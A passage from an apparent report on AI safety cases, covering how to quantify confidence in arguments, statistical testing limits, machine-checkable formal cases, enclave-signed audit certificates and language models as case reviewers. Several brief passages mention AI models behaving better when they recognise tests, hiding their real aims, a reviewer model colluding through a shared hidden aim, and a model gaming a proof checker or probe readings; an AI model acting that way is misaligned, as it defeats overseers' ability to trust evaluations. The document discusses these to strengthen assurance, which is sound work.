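Barrett and colleagues describe this bound as assuming that the claims are independent, but it holds however they are related. If they are independent, meaning that an error in one makes an error in another no more or less likely, the reader can multiply:

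confidence = (1 − *d*₁)(1 − *d*₂) … (1 − *dₙ*)

Ten claims held at 95% confidence each therefore give at least 50% confidence that all ten are true, or about 60% if they are independent. Goemans and colleagues' argument about conventional cyberattacks has six leaf claims. A reader who is 90% sure of each should be at least 40% sure that all six are true, or 53% sure if they are independent. The model may still be harmless if one of the claims is false, but the reader would need some other reason to think so.

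Confidence falls even further in long arguments. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) gives an example in which each claim depends on four others and the reader is 99% sure of each claim at the bottom. Confidence drops to 96% one level up, 85% at the second level, 52% at the third and 7% at the fourth.

Every extra claim lowers the total, which seems to penalise thorough writers. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that a writer who replaces one large leap with several small steps can often support each step much better. Standards for the most critical aircraft software require such intermediate steps. A short argument may also score well only because its writer left doubtful premises unstated, as in the invented red-teaming paragraph.

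### What a second line of argument adds

A developer can support one claim with two arguments, for instance that its model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack and that its safeguards would stop the model even if it could. The case then fails only if both arguments fail. If each has a 10% chance of failing and they are independent, the chance that both fail is 1%.

The two arguments may not be independent. Testers who are poor at drawing out a model's abilities could underestimate its hacking skill and also miss ways around its safeguards. If each argument fails 10% of the time and a shared cause like this accounts for half of those failures, both fail together about 5% of the time, so the second argument halves the doubt instead of cutting it to a tenth.

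Bloomfield and Rushby work through a similar case, in which testing gives 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code and automated analysis of the code gives 90%. If the methods fail independently, the combined confidence is 99.5%. They then multiply this by 90%, their confidence that the two methods are different enough, and get 89.5%. That is too low, because adding a second argument should not reduce confidence below what testing earned alone. Under their more cautious rule, two sound arguments together earn at least as much confidence as the stronger one, however much they overlap.

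### What a run of clean tests can show

If a model fails on a fraction *p* of requests, the chance that it passes *n* randomly chosen tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So if a model passes *n* representative tests with no failures, its failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

After 300 tests with no failures, a developer can say that the failure rate is probably below 1%. To show a rate below one in a million, it needs about three million tests with no failures, or about 4.7 million with one failure. Even that rate may be too high for a popular service, because at 100 million requests a day it would mean 100 failures a day.

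Aircraft engineers cannot run enough tests to show that they have met their reliability targets. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) calculate that testing one aircraft system for a billion hours would take about 115,000 years. An AI developer can automate millions of tests but must still draw them at random from real use. Suppose one request in a thousand comes from a skilled attacker and the model fails on half of those, so the true failure rate is 500 in a million. If the developer tests only ordinary users' requests, three million tests without a failure would wrongly suggest a rate below one in a million. The developer would also underestimate the failure rate if the model recognised tests and behaved better in them.

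Engineers need fewer tests if they already have good reason to think a system has no dangerous fault. In Bloomfield and Rushby's simplified formula, the failure rate is the chance that the system has a fault multiplied by how often a faulty system fails. Engineers relying on tests alone need about 3,000 tests without a failure to show a rate below one in a thousand. If they are 90% confident that there is no fault, they need only show that a faulty system would fail less than once in a hundred attempts, which takes about 300 tests.

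That initial confidence comes from understanding the design, and Bloomfield and Rushby think it is infeasible to understand current AI well enough. They would rather surround an AI component with simpler systems that engineers can check, and rely on those to catch its errors. But this works only if someone can specify what counts as an error, which is easier for a self-driving car's braking distance than for a conversation about chemistry.

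### Methods for assessing a whole case

Barrett and colleagues tried to quantify confidence in part of Goemans and colleagues' cyber template, using a stricter form of Claims-Arguments-Evidence that Bloomfield and Rushby introduced in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). The assessor first checks that the argument is logically sound, and critics search for defeaters. Until someone resolves a defeater or accepts it as a small remaining risk, every claim above it counts as unsupported. The assessor assigns probabilities only after these steps are complete. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) lists assessing the remaining risks as a separate part of judging confidence.

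Barrett and colleagues chose the part about novel attacks. The developer claims it would take the model offline within seven days of such an attack: one day to detect it, five to revise the safety case and one to shut the model down. Barrett and colleagues gave these claims and the assumptions behind them illustrative probabilities, mostly between 60% and 90%. Multiplying the probabilities gave about 22% confidence in the seven-day claim, and adding up the doubts gave a minimum of zero. To reach 95%, each of the seven components would need about 99.3%. They thought this would be extremely difficult, and the seven-day claim is only a small part of the template.

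If monitoring might be too slow to catch a novel attack, the assessor has to estimate the harm that could result. But the developer relies on monitoring because nobody knows what such an attack would look like, so even better arithmetic would not let anyone estimate its harm with much confidence.

Barrett and colleagues suggest estimating the input probabilities with a version of the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts makes and refines forecasts. Their version replaces the experts with language models. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce and the reasoning easier to inspect, but it does not make the estimates accurate, and models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes.

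In December 2025 Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending multiplying confidence levels or adding up doubts for general use, because both methods give very low confidence for almost any large case. They now choose a formula based on how the claims are related. Their example has three claims, held with 90%, 85% and 80% confidence.

| How the claims support the conclusion | Calculation | Confidence |
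|---|---|---|
| All are necessary; their relationship is unknown | 1 minus the sum of doubts | At least 55% |
| All are necessary and independent | Multiply the confidences | 61% |
| All are necessary, and each is more likely if the earlier ones are true | Multiply 90%, 89% and 95% | 76% |
| Each covers a different situation of equal weight | Average | 85% |
| Each supports the whole conclusion, but they overlap completely | Take the highest | 90% |
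| Each supports the whole conclusion, and they fail independently | 1 minus the product of doubts | 99.7% |

The same three judgements can give anything from 55% to 99.7% confidence depending on the formula, so the writer has to defend the choice of formula as carefully as the evidence. The new method does not help in the cyber example, because detection, revision and shutdown must all succeed in sequence, and Bloomfield and Rushby confirm that multiplication is correct there.

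Averaging confidence across situations makes sense if the system will face only one of them and nobody knows which, but a widely used AI model will face them all. If a developer is 95% confident that it has controlled cyber risk and 50% confident that it has controlled biological risk, the average is 72.5%, but the chance that it has controlled both is at most 50%.

### Counterexamples to numerical confidence

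In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016), NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway examined twelve earlier methods for calculating confidence. They reused the inventors' examples where they could, changed some inputs, and found implausible results for nine of the methods.

In one example, engineers list 21 hazards and have good evidence that they controlled 20 of them. The evidence on the remaining hazard is strongly negative, yet the system's overall safety score falls only from 0.80 to 0.77, and the argument is still accepted under the method. If the engineers list 19 of those 20 hazards as a single hazard, the score drops to 0.08 and the argument is rejected, although the system itself hasn't changed.

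Another method gave about 89% confidence in safety when the assessor was 85% sure that the list of hazards was complete. When Graydon and Holloway lowered that 85% to 0.1%, the method still gave 86% confidence in safety. Under yet another method, two incompetent engineers could earn "very high" confidence in their hazard log, because the assessor checked only whether information about their competence existed, not what it showed.

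Bloomfield and Rushby answer that their method avoids these results because assessors check the logic first, and would reject an argument with a nearly worthless hazard list before calculating anything. This deals with the extreme examples, but it helps less when a weak claim is plausible enough to pass, say at 70%, because averaging it with 20 strong claims then hides it. Bloomfield and Rushby expect assessors to notice such a claim in the figures for each part, so those figures may be more useful than the total.

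Graydon and Holloway also wanted evidence that the numbers work in practice. Different assessors should reach similar figures for the same argument, different sound arguments about one system should get similar scores, and systems with higher scores should have fewer accidents. They point out that repeatability alone would not be enough, because a method that always returns "medium" is repeatable. Until such evidence exists, they see no good reason to rely on these methods when deciding whether to operate a critical system. Bloomfield and Rushby defend their new method with reasoning and worked examples, which do not provide this evidence.

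In *Certus*, Diemert and Weber (2025) try to keep some of the precision of numbers while letting assessors use ordinary words. If an assessor calls confidence "high", the system translates the word into a range with gradual boundaries that everyone can inspect. This could prevent people from reading the same word differently, as happened before the Bay of Pigs invasion, but Diemert and Weber demonstrate it on only one example, from the car industry.

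### Whether regulators set a number

American and European aviation guidance puts the acceptable rate of catastrophic failure at one in a billion per flight hour. The US authority describes this figure as "an aid to engineering judgment", and the underlying requirement is that nobody should expect such a failure in the whole life of an aircraft type. Early regulators of nuclear protection systems typically wanted tests to show less than one failure per thousand times the system was called on. These limits on failure rates do not specify how sure the regulator must be that the argument is right.

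The AI rules in force in the EU, California and South Korea set neither kind of number. Barrett and colleagues knew of no standard guidelines for assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or long-term future, might call for a failure rate of one in a trillion, but they call their figures speculative.

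A regulator that did require a particular confidence score would also have to say how developers should calculate it. Otherwise a developer could raise its score by leaving out a doubtful claim or choosing a more favorable formula.

### Forecasts of strong cases

In January 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, the critic who thinks safety cases encourage bad reasoning, estimated how likely companies were to produce a "high-assurance" safety case for the first AI able to outperform top human experts across almost all intellectual work. Greenblatt put the chance at under 20% if companies built and used that AI within four years. A high-assurance case might have to show that the total existential risk a company creates over its lifetime is below 0.25%.

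Greenblatt expected the two main obstacles to be protecting the model from the most capable governments and ruling out that it was hiding its real aims. Greenblatt thought there was about a 15% chance that the evidence on hidden aims would turn out very favourable. Even then, the probability that the model was hiding its aims might be around 3%, and the developer would need further evidence strong enough to cut that by a factor of about twelve.

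A later survey of researchers' views concluded that developers could make safety cases for some risks, but that comprehensive ones were unlikely for at least four years. The survey is only partly independent support because its evidence includes Greenblatt's forecast. Joshua Clymer, the lead author of the 2024 proposal, said in the survey that companies could not give high assurance against extinction-level risks from vastly superhuman AI for at least five years. He thought they might still become more than 90% confident of its safety after a couple of years of careful research. That would leave a doubt of up to 10% about human extinction, far above any limit suggested in the safety case literature.

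Clymer was more hopeful about chemical and biological misuse. He thought companies could already provide high assurance there, partly because Anthropic's safeguards had withstood thousands of hours of attack by skilled testers. Anthropic later found an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, which weakens that example.

Greenblatt's four-year forecast runs until January 2029, so it is still unresolved. Greenblatt also doubted that a company would stop for years because it lacked a strong case. OpenAI's training pause in August 2026 does not settle this, because it was much shorter and was meant to strengthen safeguards. The inability argument that METR accepted for Anthropic's models would not work for the AI that Greenblatt had in mind.

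## Making a case that a machine can check

Confidence in a safety case's leaf claims does little to support the top claim if the top claim does not follow from them. In a machine-checkable case, the writer puts the argument in a formal language so that a program can test whether the conclusion follows. The program gives the same answer every time, whereas the two reviewers in Greenwell and colleagues' study read the same arguments and mostly found different faults.

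In *Logic and Epistemology in Safety Cases* (2013), John Rushby, who devised Assurance 2.0 with Robin Bloomfield, distinguishes two kinds of doubt about a safety case. "Logic doubt" concerns whether the reasoning is correct, given what the writer knows. "Epistemic doubt" concerns whether the writer's knowledge of the system, its surroundings and its hazards is accurate and complete. He thinks programs can largely eliminate logic doubt, which would free human reviewers to concentrate on epistemic doubt.

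### From prose to formulas

In the invented red-teaming paragraph, twelve experts spent four weeks seeking help with a biological weapon and found only public information. To formalise the argument, the writer first names its terms and defines each one in ordinary words:

- `model`: the AI model that the developer will release
- `found_only_public(x)`: the experts found nothing in x's answers beyond public information
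- `thorough(x)`: the experts would have found any non-public help that an attacker could get from x
- `only_public(x)`: x gives attackers nothing beyond public information
- `no_help(x)`: x gives no meaningful help with a biological weapon

The writer then states the claims as formulas, adds the rules that join them, and attaches evidence to the leaf claim:

```
1. found_only_public(model)                  [evidence: experts' report]
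2. IF found_only_public(x) AND thorough(x)
   THEN only_public(x)                       [rule]
3. IF only_public(x) THEN no_help(x)         [rule]

Top claim: no_help(model)
```

The checker works backwards from the top claim. By line 3, it needs `only_public(model)`. By line 2, that requires both `found_only_public(model)` and `thorough(model)`. Line 1 supplies one of these, but nothing supplies the other, so the checker rejects the top claim. It accepts the claim once the writer adds the missing premise:

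```
4. thorough(model)                           [evidence: still to come]
```

The checker accepts line 4 even though the developer has no evidence for it yet, but now that the premise is written down, a reviewer can ask for the evidence. Line 4 combines several of the premises that the paragraph left out, such as that the experts covered every stage of making a weapon. A careful writer would give each its own line.

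The paragraph also mentioned errors in the model's answers, but the formal argument does not use them. If public information cannot be meaningful help, as line 3 assumes, it does not matter whether the answers were correct. A developer who doubts line 3 would have to add the errors to the argument and argue that they would stop an attacker.

In *Mechanized Support For Assurance Case Argumentation*, Rushby (2013) describes translating a six-paragraph prose case into the language of PVS, a proof-checking system. He saw a similar gap as soon as he began, because the last paragraph, about how rigorously engineers had developed the software, did not connect properly to the rest. The writer's explanation of a step also does not help it pass the check. In the formal language of *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025), the name of a strategy is just a label, and a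 step is sound only if the smaller goals imply the larger one.

Rushby also lets reviewers challenge a case: each premise has a defeater that they can switch on or off. In his example, the reviewers worry that two hazards might occur together. They switch on the defeater for the premise that the existing protections would cope, and the proof fails. The developers add a second argument, from experience with a similar system. The reviewers doubt the similarity and switch on that argument's defeater too, and the proof fails again. Finally, they decide that either premise might be wrong but not both, and the proof succeeds. PVS cannot check whether that decision is right, and both arguments could fail if they share a weakness.

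### What the checker leaves open

A valid proof can start from false premises. Rushby used PVS to verify a version of the ontological argument, producing a formally correct proof that God exists. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to examine the premises or ask whether the formal conclusion means that God exists. A safety case needs the same examination. Rushby would let the writer support a premise that nobody can usefully formalise by invoking a rule that amounts to "because an expert says so" and attaching the expert's reasons. He would then break large judgements of this kind into smaller ones. He expects claims of completeness, such as the claim that engineers have found every hazard, to be especially hard to justify.

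The formulas may also mean something different from the prose. Graydon's *Formal Assurance Arguments* gives the example of a program that is told that banks are next to rivers and that the Desert Bank is a bank, and concludes that the Desert Bank is next to a river. The symbol `no_help` could cause the same trouble. Line 3 is plausible if the symbol means no help to experts, but probably false if it means no help to beginners, and the checker cannot tell which is meant. Likewise, if the writer uses `model` for both the version the experts tested and the version the developer releases, the checker will treat them as the same.

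Acar and Goldweber (2026), in *Safe Autoformalization*, propose a way to compare a formula with the sentence it is meant to express. A formula is "sufficient" if its truth guarantees the sentence, and "necessary" if the sentence guarantees the formula. Suppose the claim is that a model does not double beginners' success rate. The formula "the rate does not rise" is sufficient, while "the rate does not triple" is only necessary. Proving the weaker formula would not establish the claim, so top claims need sufficient formulas. For premises, a necessary formula is the safe choice, because evidence for the sentence then also supports the formula.

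In Acar and Goldweber's method, a language model writes candidate formulas, a solver ranks them by logical strength, and searches then compare them with the sentence. The two authors verified their proofs about the method in Lean, a proof assistant. But when the sentence is ordinary prose, a language model judges whether one statement implies another, so the guarantee holds only if that model accepts no false implications.

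Finally, the top claim may be the wrong one. Even a perfect proof that a model gives no help with biological weapons would not cover cyberattacks. Rushby wrote in 2013 that all software-related incidents in commercial aircraft had come from faulty system-level requirements or from mismatches between those requirements and the software's own. If he was right, proving that the code met its requirements would not have prevented those incidents.

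### The tools and their trials

DARPA, the US defence research agency, funded CLARISSA, a set of tools for Assurance 2.0. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (Murugesan, Wong and colleagues, 2024) describes how CLARISSA checks the meaning of a case as well as its layout. For each claim, the writer records an object, a property and an environment, such as "ArduCopter software", "fit for purpose" and "intended environment". The tool turns claims into logical statements, arguments into rules and evidence into facts. A reasoning program called s(CASP) then tests whether the top claim follows and explains why if it does not.

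Experts can add rules about their own field. One rule might forbid a case from claiming both that a system "has no vulnerabilities" and that it "has residual security risks". Another might require the developer to finish every assessment. In the trial on ArduCopter, an open-source drone autopilot, this kind of check showed that the case did not record the security assessment as complete. Such rules catch faults that a purely logical check would miss, but only those that someone anticipated. Murugesan and colleagues also tried the approach on avionics and nuclear cases and report positive feedback from people who write and assess safety cases. They do not report how many faults the tool found that human reviewers had missed.

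According to Graydon's survey, Denney, Pai and colleagues, who built the AdvoCATE toolset, generate parts of a safety case from computer proofs about aircraft software and join them to parts that people have written. They also proposed labelling the boxes in a diagram so that an engineer could search for every hazard that is unlikely but catastrophic. Graydon noticed that their formal rules for GSN forbade one goal from directly supporting another, which the GSN standard allows, so anyone who relies on a checker has to check its rules too.

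Nemouchi, Foster and colleagues (2019) built Isabelle/SACM, which lets writers combine formal proofs with informal evidence in a safety case written in the proof assistant Isabelle. They tested it mainly on Tokeneer, a benchmark system that controls entry to a secure area. In *A Lean Approach to Building Valid Model-Based Safety Arguments*, Viger, Murphy and colleagues convert informal claims into Lean, another proof assistant, divide them into smaller claims and generate proofs that the division is correct. They demonstrated this on two published safety cases.

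Computers can also produce some of the evidence. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) turns the requirements in a robot's safety case into statements that verification tools can check against a model of its software. Frontier AI developers have no comparable description of how their models work inside, which is why Bloomfield and Rushby consider proposals for "Guaranteed Safe AI" speculative. A developer could still formalise the argument that connects its test results to the top claim, but the results would still be ordinary test evidence.

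### Cases that change as results arrive

A formal case also makes it easier to see what a new result affects. If the developer in the example learns that the experts overlooked one stage of making a weapon, line 4 loses its support, and a program can list every claim that depended on line 4. In a dynamic safety case, new results reopen claims automatically.

*Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, which Zhao presented at the AAAI 2026 conference, describes a system for making a safety case that a machine can check. The system stores each test result as a record with a property, a description, a measure, a value, a link to the evidence and the conditions of the test. It uses rules to combine these records as developers assemble a product, and it blocks any release that breaks the safety policy.

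Zhao demonstrates the system on an illustrative chatbot that looks up answers in a collection of documents. The collection starts with 8,000 documents rated 95% accurate. The developer adds 2,000 rated 80% accurate, and the system calculates a new average of 92%. After release, monitoring finds factual errors in 5% of 1,000 sampled answers. The policy requires a rate below 3%, so the system alerts the engineers. Because the rate is also above 4%, the system restores the previous version.

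The calculation is easy to check, but the rules behind it need their own justification. The 92% average is of little use to someone whose questions all concern the new documents. Zhao also suggests that when two models vote, the weaker model's accuracy under attack is a conservative estimate of their joint accuracy. For models that are right 80% and 60% of the time, this gives 60%. But if the product picks the wrong answer whenever the models disagree, it could be right only 40% of the time, so a program that applied Zhao's rule perfectly could still overstate safety.

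Zhao accepts that the system works best for things people can measure. For matters such as ethical review, Zhao proposes requiring a signed expert judgement before release, much like Rushby's "because an expert says so".

Lee and colleagues envisage three connected tools: a builder that updates a case after each design change or test, a validator for government or accredited reviewers, and a registry of approved versions. These could help a developer meet the EU Code's requirement to update a model report when something undermines the report's justification. However, someone would still have to connect unexpected events to the case. For example, if no claim mentions a company's test network, a break-in from that network will not cause any claim to be reopened.

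### A signed certificate for EU submissions

A formal case can cite a test result, but its reader still has to trust that result. Seth and Sankarapu propose that by 2028 a developer's submission under Article 55 of the EU AI Act could include a machine-readable "verifier certificate". It would come from a 72-hour audit inside a secure enclave, a part of a computer that the hardware isolates even from the operating system. Neither the Act nor the Code requires such a certificate.

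*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains how a reader can check an enclave's output. The processor signs a report on the code and data it loaded. The reader then checks that the signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer, that the code's digital fingerprint matches a trusted reference, and that a one-time number shows the report is fresh. The reader has to trust the manufacturer and the enclave's design, but does not need to see the AI model's weights.

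The verifier certificate would contain the enclave's fingerprint and two results from the trial that Seth and Sankarapu propose. The first measures how well a probe detects dangerous requests from the model's internal state. The minimum score would be 0.95, meaning the probe ranks a random dangerous request above a random harmless one 95% of the time. The second measures how much less often the model refuses when testers disable the parts that seem to make it refuse. An independent body would set the minimum standards so that the developer and its chosen checker could not agree on easier ones.

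*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar system for ordinary safety benchmarks. The developer and auditor load the model, the test code and the data into an enclave, run the tests and publish the signed results in a public registry. Users could then check that they are using a model that passed.

| What a regulator wants to know | What a certificate would show |
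|---|---|
| Did this test produce this score on this model? | Yes, if the enclave and its signing keys are secure |
| Do customers use the same model? | Only if the service also proves which model it runs |
| Did the developer hide worse results? | Not unless the hardware records every run |
| Does the test measure the danger in question? | No |
| Is the remaining risk acceptable? | No |

*Beyond Training* (2026) reports that although Google and Amazon both sell secure computing environments, neither Google's service for running Gemini nor Amazon's Bedrock yet lets customers confirm that a model's answers came from one.

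Hidden results are a serious problem because a developer could run a test repeatedly and submit only the best result. If an unsafe model has a 5% chance of passing by luck, it has a 64% chance of passing at least once in 20 independent attempts. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that secure start-up software might stop a developer from deleting certificates or failing to create them. The software would not help if the developer ran the tests on computers that nobody else knew about.

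A certificate would narrow the audit gap for tests that run entirely on a computer. It could not confirm that 12% of untrained people completed a laboratory exercise with the model's help, because the processor has no direct access to who took part or what they did at the bench. Seth and Sankarapu also warn that a developer could train a model to produce good probe readings without making it safer.

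### Language models as writers and reviewers

Formalising a long case by hand takes a lot of work, and language models can now do some of it. CLARISSA uses them to identify the object, property and environment in each claim, although Murugesan and colleagues call this support limited. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) reports that most researchers who generate safety cases automatically have used OpenAI's GPT models and GSN. It examines the less explored task of having models review finished cases.

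Other researchers ask models to find defeaters. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) calls this promising but notes that the methods cover only some kinds of defeater and still depend on human judgement. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) reports that two safety experts agreed little about the quality of model-written defeaters, so the researchers trained a program to score them. They tried it on a car's adaptive cruise control and the Large Hadron Collider.

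That makes scoring more consistent but not necessarily more accurate. A regulator would want to know what share of real faults a model misses and how often it raises false alarms. Nobody can calculate either rate without a reliable list of the real faults, which is hard to compile if experts disagree. Researchers could avoid this problem by planting known faults in sound arguments, as Greenwell and colleagues planned to do with human reviewers.

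Using an AI model to judge the safety case for a similar model adds another risk, because related models may overlook the same faults. If the two models share a hidden aim, the reviewer might also overlook evidence of that aim. In Clymer and colleagues' terms, relying on an AI reviewer is a deference argument, so the developer would first have to show that the reviewer is trustworthy.

A formal checker gives some protection, since it applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof. But a model could get a proof to pass by adding line 4 as an assumption. The forum post *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* warns that formal code can be sloppy too. It describes a computer scientist who believed that Lean supported his solution to a major mathematical problem, although Lean was still marking errors in it. Reviewers need to confirm that the whole proof passes and then check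 its list of assumptions for steps that should have been proved.

### Graydon's objection

Graydon doubts that formalising safety arguments is worth the effort. He surveyed 20 papers that proposed it in some form and found that none gave substantial evidence of a benefit. Several claimed that automatic checking would justify more confidence, but they did not show that the errors a checker can catch are common in real safety cases.

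A checker catches formal fallacies, such as assuming the conclusion or contradicting a premise. Graydon reviewed the seven kinds of fault that Greenwell and colleagues had found and concluded that none was strictly a formal fallacy. The most common, with 16 instances, was giving the wrong reasons for a claim. A writer can turn such a mistake into a formal rule, and the checker will apply the rule without detecting the mistake. In the red-teaming example, a careless writer could replace lines 2 and 3 with "IF `found_only_public(x)` THEN `no_help(x)`". The conclusion would then follow without line 4, which would hide the gap again.

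He also fears that formal notation would shut out people who need to read the case, such as managers, mechanical engineers and safety assessors. The best person to spot that line 3 is false may be a biologist who never learned to read formal logic. If such readers miss more dangerous mistakes than the checker catches, formalisation could make systems less safe.

Rushby replies in part that a reader can learn a lot by removing premises and watching the proof fail. He also acknowledges that the benefits are a hypothesis and suggests that researchers test it. Nemouchi and colleagues accept that safety cases are mainly for people to read. Murugesan and colleagues therefore keep the ordinary sentences and add only a small amount of formal labelling. Bloomfield and Rushby note in a 2024 summary of Assurance 2.0 that the method as a whole keeps claims in natural language. This would let the biologist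 read the case, though someone still has to check that the labels match the sentences.

These compromises address the worry about readers better than the worry about evidence. Graydon proposed experiments to settle both. Researchers could time reviewers with and without automatic checking, count the formal fallacies they miss, and test how well readers from different professions understand each version. Language models have probably made formal cases easier to write since then, but that does not show whether a regulator's staff would make better decisions with one.

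### What regulators accept

The EU's Code, California's SB 53 and South Korea's AI Basic Act do not call for a machine-checkable case. The Code lets developers choose the layout of a model report, so a developer could attach such a case, but the AI Office has no duty to run the checker or give the result any weight.

Aviation comes closer, because DO-333, a supplement to the main standard for aircraft software, covers the use of formal methods to produce evidence. An applicant can support a claim with a proof that software meets its specification, but this is much narrower than formalising the whole argument that an aircraft is safe. Lee and colleagues' validator, which is still a proposal, would let government reviewers check complete AI safety cases.
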